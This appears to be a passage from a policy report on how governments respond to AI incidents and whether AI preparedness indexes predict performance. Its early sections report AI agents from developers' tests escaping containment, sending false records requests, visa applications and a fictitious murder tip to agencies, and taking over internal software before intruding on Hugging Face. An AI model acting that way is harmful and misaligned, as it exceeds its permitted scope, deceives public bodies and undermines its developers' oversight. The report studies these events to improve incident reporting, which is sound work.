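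Virginia was one of the states affected. In October, Governor Abigail Spanberger said that Anthropic's agents had submitted fake public records requests through the state education department's website, and that officials believed the agents had not reached any sensitive information, according to Potomac Local. She ordered the review of connected state data systems at the same time. The public account does not give the dates when the agents made the requests or when the department learned of them, so other states cannot judge whether Virginia reacted quickly.

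On a plain reading, the state frontier laws would not cover any of these submissions, because they injured nobody and the models gave the false information to the police, the State Department and a school agency, not to their developer. The harm was small, but the weakness could matter more in a benefits system. A few thousand false unemployment claims from a runaway test could delay real claims, even if the state paid none of the false ones.

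### The October reporting instruction

On October 10, the day after Anthropic published its report on these cases, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies they had to report incidents and repair the damage. In a statement to Axios, the task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. It also demanded that companies cooperate with state and federal law enforcement and said it would not tolerate late reporting, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, called on Anthropic to be fully open with the public and everyone affected.

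The instruction probably did not create an enforceable duty. The task force named no penalty and no way to check compliance, and it had not yet adopted its charter. A week later, Clayton was still saying the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Companies may comply anyway, especially if they expect officials to find out when they don't, because the federal government buys their products and showed in June that it could take a model off the market overnight.

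The instruction required companies to report immediately, which is hard to enforce without a deadline in hours and a defined starting point. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the Philadelphia tip. That would have met California's 15-day limit, if the law had covered the event. It would have missed New York's 72-hour limit by six days and the 48-hour limit proposed in California's November report by a week.

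Short reporting deadlines can pull people away from stopping an attack, since the same people may have to write the report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account once the event is over. They think many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, could be reported later than an emergency that needs the police. That delay is reasonable for the full account, but the first notice should still be quick, because a company often can't tell at the start how far its agents have gone. OpenAI's responders judged on June 27 that they did not need to stop a test, and learned eight days later that agents had taken control of the software.

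The federal practices for AI training already define "control incident" in a way the task force can use, and the definition includes events that hurt nobody. If a binding rule used that definition, set a reporting deadline in hours and named an office that takes reports day and night, a company would know what to report and officials could tell when a report was late.

### The rise in criminal attacks

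Criminals and other attackers also used AI more in the autumn, and governments had less help from developers against them. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

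The British warning therefore came 8 to 12 weeks after the rise began, and the FBI's came at least five weeks after the campaigns began. Both agencies may have warned likely targets privately before then. A public warning about a trend takes longer than one about a single attack, because analysts need enough cases to be sure the number is rising.

SB 53 is little help when attackers use open models, because the developers don't see the attacks and so can't report them. Victims have reporting duties under other laws, such as California's requirement that hacked companies disclose data breaches, but those duties usually begin after the damage is done.

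The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. State agencies could follow that practice in September or in December without knowing which model an attacker was using. The delay in the warnings probably mattered less to these agencies than how long they took to install security updates.

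### The June and December cases compared

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the US government first and were withholding their methods. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

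It is unknown whether the government acted faster in December than in June. In June, less than a day passed between Amazon's complaint and the shutdown. For December, the companies have not said when they found the weaknesses or when they told officials. Before the public announcement, on December 2, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

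The two cases differ more clearly in their legal basis. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to act in June under a disputed reading of export law. In December the companies came forward voluntarily, and the government has announced no order against them. State frontier laws do not appear to have required a report, because a mathematical discovery that has harmed nobody does not meet their definitions of an incident.

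Coordination was also better in December than in June. Commerce issued its June letter without an interagency review, and the order cut off users in allied countries, including Britain, whose institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. In December the US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and saw no immediate threat. Two rival companies also released a joint statement, so the public did not have to reconcile separate accounts.

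Some of this improvement may have come from experience. By December the government had a task force on AI, and the companies had signed the White House Accord and seen what happened to Anthropic in June. But cooperation was also easier in December because neither company had to withdraw a product. Officials had no reason to demand it, since withdrawing a model would not have removed the weaknesses. The June incident is a better guide to how the government would treat a company that refuses a request. The government got what it wanted within hours, but its authority was uncertain and its remedy was much broader than the problem.

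The December response may also have reached states late. The National Security Agency's advice was for the most sensitive national networks, and it is unclear whether any state got an early briefing. State tax, benefits and health systems depend on encryption, and replacing it in old software can take years. A state can begin by listing the systems that use the older standards, even without knowing what the companies found.

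### Incidents that nobody reported

The cases above are only those that somebody found and disclosed. According to Mission Local, Reuters discovered a May incident that OpenAI had not made public, in which the company's agents hijacked a German website. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents." In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that this did not prove the others had none. Meta's disclosure soon afterward supports that point. A company that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches.

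This also makes delays in detection look shorter than they are. If one false submission from July was discovered after 72 days and another is still undetected in a government inbox, only the first delay can be measured. Officials could look for undetected submissions by searching a year of a state's web form entries for bursts of similar ones, then asking AI companies whether their agents sent them.

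It is harder to know what would have happened if governments had acted differently. In the June case, nobody can tell whether an attacker would have used the jailbreak in the 18 days Fable was unavailable. The shutdown prevented very little if other public models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, but it may have prevented a serious attack if CAISI had evidence of something worse.

The dates of the Hugging Face intrusion allow a rough test of the reporting deadlines. Suppose that California's law had covered any loss of control, including one that harmed nobody, and that the reporting period had started on July 5, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over internal software. With a 15-day limit, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. With a 48-hour limit, it would have been due on July 7, two days before the intrusion began and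 the same day that OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The Office of Emergency Services had no power to order OpenAI to stop, but it could then have asked the company to wait, or warned likely targets if it could identify them.

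## Preparedness scorecards and whether they predict performance

A real incident shows how well a government responds, but only after the damage is done. Scorecards try to rank governments beforehand, and several organizations now publish them for AI. Most measure how ready a government or an economy is to use AI, and few of their items concern layoffs or attacks.

### What the AI indexes count

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has scored 174 countries on their preparedness for AI as of 2023. Its *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is the average of four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labor policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each part is the average of its own indicators. Two of the 29 listed indicators deal directly with job loss. One covers retraining and job matching, and the other is the share of people with social protection. Together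 they make up about 4.5 percent of the score of a country with complete data. The reliability of the postal service counts for slightly more than social protection because it belongs to a part with fewer indicators. The only security indicator is the number of secure internet servers per million people. The IMF says that the index focuses on adopting AI and advises against using it to rank countries.

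The Government AI Readiness Index, from the advisory firm Oxford Insights, covers more of what a government would need in a crisis. It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in six groups (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). The resilience group covers how a government manages the social and economic effects of AI and whether it prepares for new risks to national security. The other five cover policy, governance, infrastructure, government use of AI and the wider AI industry. A country's overall rank can therefore differ from its resilience rank. Jamaica is 99th overall but 52nd for resilience. The United States is first overall with 88.36, ahead of France with 80.81 and Britain with 77.75, although Britain spends far more than the United States on its model-testing institute.

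Three other projects score US states. Rutgers' *The State AI Readiness Index* (2025) sorts states into high, medium and low readiness based on government policy, AI workforce, data and infrastructure. These groups are preliminary because many states don't publish the data the researchers need, and the researchers were still reviewing the index's weights.

Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rates all 50 states and Washington, D.C., on four stages of using AI: readiness, piloting, implementation and impact. Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, relied mainly on public documents and news coverage and let states correct its drafts. It found little public data on whether AI had improved services, so for the impact stage it often rated a state's capacity to evaluate its AI instead. No state reached the top level for implementation or impact.

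Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy that advises governments, scored state economies on factors such as science degrees, venture funding, patents and the number of AI bills in *Are US States Ready for the AI Economy?* (Kothari, Newman-Martin and colleagues, 2025). It also surveyed state economic and workforce officials. Of those surveyed, 36 percent said their state had a task force or an official for AI's effects on workers, but only 18 percent said it was moving ahead with a coordinated plan. Such a plan might include only courses in AI skills, which would not help a state pay benefits after mass layoffs.

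| Index | Items on job loss | Items on security threats | Items on incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMF | Retraining and job matching; social protection | Secure internet servers | None |
| Oxford Insights (Iida and colleagues) | Part of the resilience group | Part of the resilience group | Not one of the six groups |
| Rutgers | Not one of the four subjects | Not one of the four subjects | Not one of the four subjects |
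| Code for America | None | Risks from the state's own AI | Only for the state's own AI |
| Boston Consulting Group (Kothari and colleagues) | A survey question on plans for AI's effects on workers | None | None |

Some indexes focus on the dangers of AI. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) covers AI safety incidents, national safety institutes and the state of a country's cybersecurity. The *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, from GCSCC, a research center at Oxford University, covers attackers' use of AI and the security of AI systems. Both score countries, so neither would help a governor compare states.

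### How far the indexes agree

Indexes with similar names can reach very different results. In 2025, Rutgers placed California in its high group, Texas in the middle and South Carolina at the bottom. That same year, Code for America rated all three "Established," the second-highest of four readiness levels. Code for America's 2026 report also contradicts itself. The text lists New York among the states that had reached the top level for piloting AI, but the table rates it two levels lower.

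International indexes disagree too. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five of them and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Adding two newer indexes lowered the average to 0.33. Estonia ranks 5th on the IMF's index and 32nd on one that emphasizes private investment and start-ups. Some of the disagreement arises because the indexes cover different dates and countries, but much of it reflects different ideas of what a country should be ready for.

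None of the state ratings should replace a test of emergency performance. In the first year of the pandemic, Rhode Island paid new unemployment claims on time far more often than Oregon did, yet Code for America now rates Oregon one level higher for AI readiness. The two measures are six years apart and cover different things, so this does not prove the rating wrong. It does show why legislators should not assume that a state rated ready for AI can handle a wave of layoffs.

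### How weights can reverse a ranking

Anyone who combines several indicators into one score has to decide how much each should count. The table below shows scores out of 100 for two invented states on three indicators.

| | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI in state agencies | 90 | 50 |
| Ability to pay benefits in a surge | 40 | 80 |
| Response to a cyberattack | 50 | 60 |
| **Total if AI use counts for 60% and the others for 20% each** | **72** | **58** |
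| **Total if AI use counts for 20% and the others for 40% each** | **54** | **66** |

State A's first total is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 72. If the other two indicators have equal weights, State A leads whenever AI use makes up more than about 38 percent of the score. The right weights depend on what the score is for, so more data would not settle them. A software company choosing where to sell might reasonably prefer the weights that favor State A, but a governor worried about layoffs and attacks should not.

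The choice of weights matters less in some indexes than in this example. The IMF recalculated its index with a statistical method that derives the weights from the data and got equivalent results, probably because the index covers countries from very poor to very rich, and rich countries do better on most of the indicators. US states are much more alike, so their rankings could depend more on the weights.

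Averages can also hide weaknesses. With equal weights, a third state that scored 100 for AI use, 100 for paying benefits and 0 for responding to an attack would average 67. It would rank above the other two even though it couldn't help its residents in an attack.

A high score may also mean only that other governments are less prepared. The IMF scales each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If every country were unprepared for a particular threat, the least unprepared would still score 1.

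### What COVID-19 revealed about preparedness scores

No AI disaster has been large enough to test the AI indexes, so the closest test comes from public health. In October 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic began, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on 140 questions about their ability to deal with outbreaks. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the United States came first with 83.5.

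Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, tested whether countries with higher scores found their first case sooner and had fewer deaths. The scores explained little of either. The correlation between a country's score and its reported deaths per million by July 1, 2020, was 0.31, so higher-scoring countries tended to have somewhat more deaths. After adjusting for other factors, the score no longer had a significant effect, but age did, with each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher.

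The study's test of detection speed was flawed. The researchers counted days from December 31, 2019, for every country, because nobody knew when the virus had reached each one. Countries with more air travel from China found cases sooner, probably in large part because the virus arrived there sooner. Other early studies also gave evidence against the index. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* describes two, one of 195 countries and one of 38 mostly rich countries, that found the index predicted performance poorly.

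Part of the trouble was how countries counted deaths. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 people per million in each of two countries. The one with the better health system tests widely and records 90 percent of the deaths, while the other records 40 percent. The official figures are 900 and 400 per million, so the first country appears to have done more than twice as badly. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that the puzzling early results came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in the countries that scored well.

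*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems one at a time. The table shows the ratio of death rates associated with each additional 10 percent on the index, measured 300 days after a country's first reported case and adjusted for national income. A ratio below 1 means higher-scoring countries had lower death rates.

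| How the researchers measured deaths | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for unreported deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for unreported deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, each extra 10 percent was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths, though the range for the ratio extends to 1.00, which would mean no effect. The association was stronger 100 days after the first case, when the ratio was 0.84, or 16 percent fewer deaths.

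The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also depended on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

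The United States remained an exception, with the highest score in the world and one of the highest death rates among rich countries. The index could show that the country had laboratories, plans and experts, but not whether leaders would use them well or the public would follow their advice.

A recent study suggests that much of the index's apparent success came from comparing rich countries with poorer ones. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict, to avoid relying on each country's count of COVID-19 deaths. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker within advanced and emerging economies taken separately, and in most years it was not statistically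 significant. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, so it was not a true test of forecasting.

If preparedness scores do little to predict differences in performance among rich countries, a ranking of US states on AI preparedness may predict even less. The states share a federal government and a currency, and they differ much less in wealth than the world's countries do.

Agreement between two indexes is not good evidence that either one predicts performance. Haider and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, yet neither predicted early deaths. The AI indexes from the IMF and Oxford Insights have an even higher correlation, 0.93, according to Levy Yeyati, but both may be measuring how wealthy and well run a country is.

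The pandemic studies offer some guidance on which items are worth scoring. Jang and colleagues found that only two of the index's six parts, early detection and the general risk environment, had a significant link to excess deaths in 2021. Detection also had one of the strongest links to lower death rates in the study that corrected for unreported deaths. For AI, this supports a separate score for how quickly a government notices an intrusion or a rise in layoffs.

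Counts of AI incidents could mislead in the same way as counts of deaths. Suppose AI agents from a runaway test send false forms to two states, and only one state searches its records. That state might report 30 incidents and the other none. An index that subtracted points for each reported incident would then give a lower score to the state that searched.

### FEMA's alternative to ranking

FEMA requires states that take certain federal preparedness grants to set capability targets for the threats that would strain them most. Each year, these states report how far they fall short of each target and what they lack, such as equipment or training. The shortfalls are measured in people or hours, which a legislature can turn into a budget request more easily than it can a ranking of states.

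GAO has found serious weaknesses in this system. In 2013 it told Congress that FEMA still lacked clear, objective and quantifiable measures for identifying gaps. FEMA later made the targets more quantitative, but in 2020 GAO found that FEMA had not yet determined how to close the gaps the states were reporting.

States that score themselves may also exaggerate a gap to win a grant, or hide one to avoid embarrassment. Several states may count the same help. If three neighbors each plan to borrow the same 20 cybersecurity specialists, all three can report meeting their targets, but an attack on all three at once would leave two of them with nobody. The World Health Organization's evaluation partly addresses these problems by having outsiders check each country's assessment. Officials from another state could check a state's scores in the same way.

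### Two AI targets and their scores

A state could use this method to prepare for AI agents that flood its unemployment system with false claims. The figures in the two targets below are illustrative.

In a week with 20,000 false claims from AI agents and 10,000 genuine ones, a state should flag 95 percent of the false claims within 48 hours and pay 90 percent of the genuine claimants on time.

The target covers both catching false claims and paying genuine claimants because either would be easy to do alone. A state could catch every false claim by freezing all claims, or pay every genuine claimant by dropping its checks. To score a state against the target, testers would mix invented claims into a copy of its system and have the usual staff process them.

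The federal government needs a target for passing on warnings.

When an AI company first reports that its agents are attacking other networks, the federal government should speak to someone able to act at each of 40 organizations at risk within 2 hours, at any time of day. It should send technical details to the security chiefs of all 50 states within 24 hours of the report.

An outside team would score this by sending an unannounced practice report on a night or weekend. Suppose both governments hold their drills and get these results:

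| Task | Target | Result | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State: flag false claims within 48 hours | 19,000 | 18,200 | 800 claims |
| State: pay genuine claimants on time | 9,000 | 8,400 | 600 people |
| Federal: warn organizations within 2 hours | 40 | 31 | 9 organizations |
| Federal: send details to states within 24 hours | 50 | 50 | None |

Neither government should average its two results. The federal government achieved 78 percent on the warnings and 100 percent on the details, and an average of 89 percent would hide the nine organizations that received no warning. The government should then find out why they were missed. If their phone numbers were out of date, correcting them might cost almost nothing. If one duty officer had to make all 40 calls, the government would need more staff on call or an automatic alert.

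### How agencies can game each kind of measure

Input measures count what a government has, such as money, staff, laws and computers. Most of the AI indexes rely on them because they are cheap to collect and hard to falsify. But a government can add an input without becoming more capable, for example by naming a chief AI officer who has no budget or power. Boston Consulting Group's index counts pending bills, so a legislator could raise a state's score by introducing one that will never pass. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies or chasing patents. Even when nobody games an input, it may not predict performance. The average high cost multiple, which measures the reserves behind unemployment benefits, was a poor predictor of how quickly states paid people in 2020.

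Process measures record what an agency does with its inputs, including how fast it works in a drill or a real incident. They are closer to preparedness than the inputs alone, but an agency can improve its results by choosing an easy scenario, scheduling the drill for a day when its best people are at work, or starting the clock late. If an alarm sounds at 1 a.m., a manager declares an incident at 9 a.m., and the agency warns its hospitals at 10 a.m., it can report a response time of one hour instead of nine by counting from the declaration. The rules should require timing from the first alarm, and someone outside the agency should keep the records.

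Outcome measures record what happened to people, such as how many missed a benefit payment or lost their water supply. These results matter most, but disasters are rare and luck affects the outcomes. A state that nobody attacked this year may be no safer than one that stopped three attacks.

Agencies can also improve an outcome figure while serving the public worse. The federal measure of prompt unemployment payments counts a claim only when the state pays it. Suppose an agency can make 1,000 first payments this month, and 200 people have already waited too long to be paid on time. Paying those 200 and 800 newer claimants gives an on-time rate of 80 percent. Paying 1,000 newer claimants instead raises the rate to 100 percent but leaves the 200 waiting. Publishing the number of unpaid claims and the age of the oldest one would expose this.
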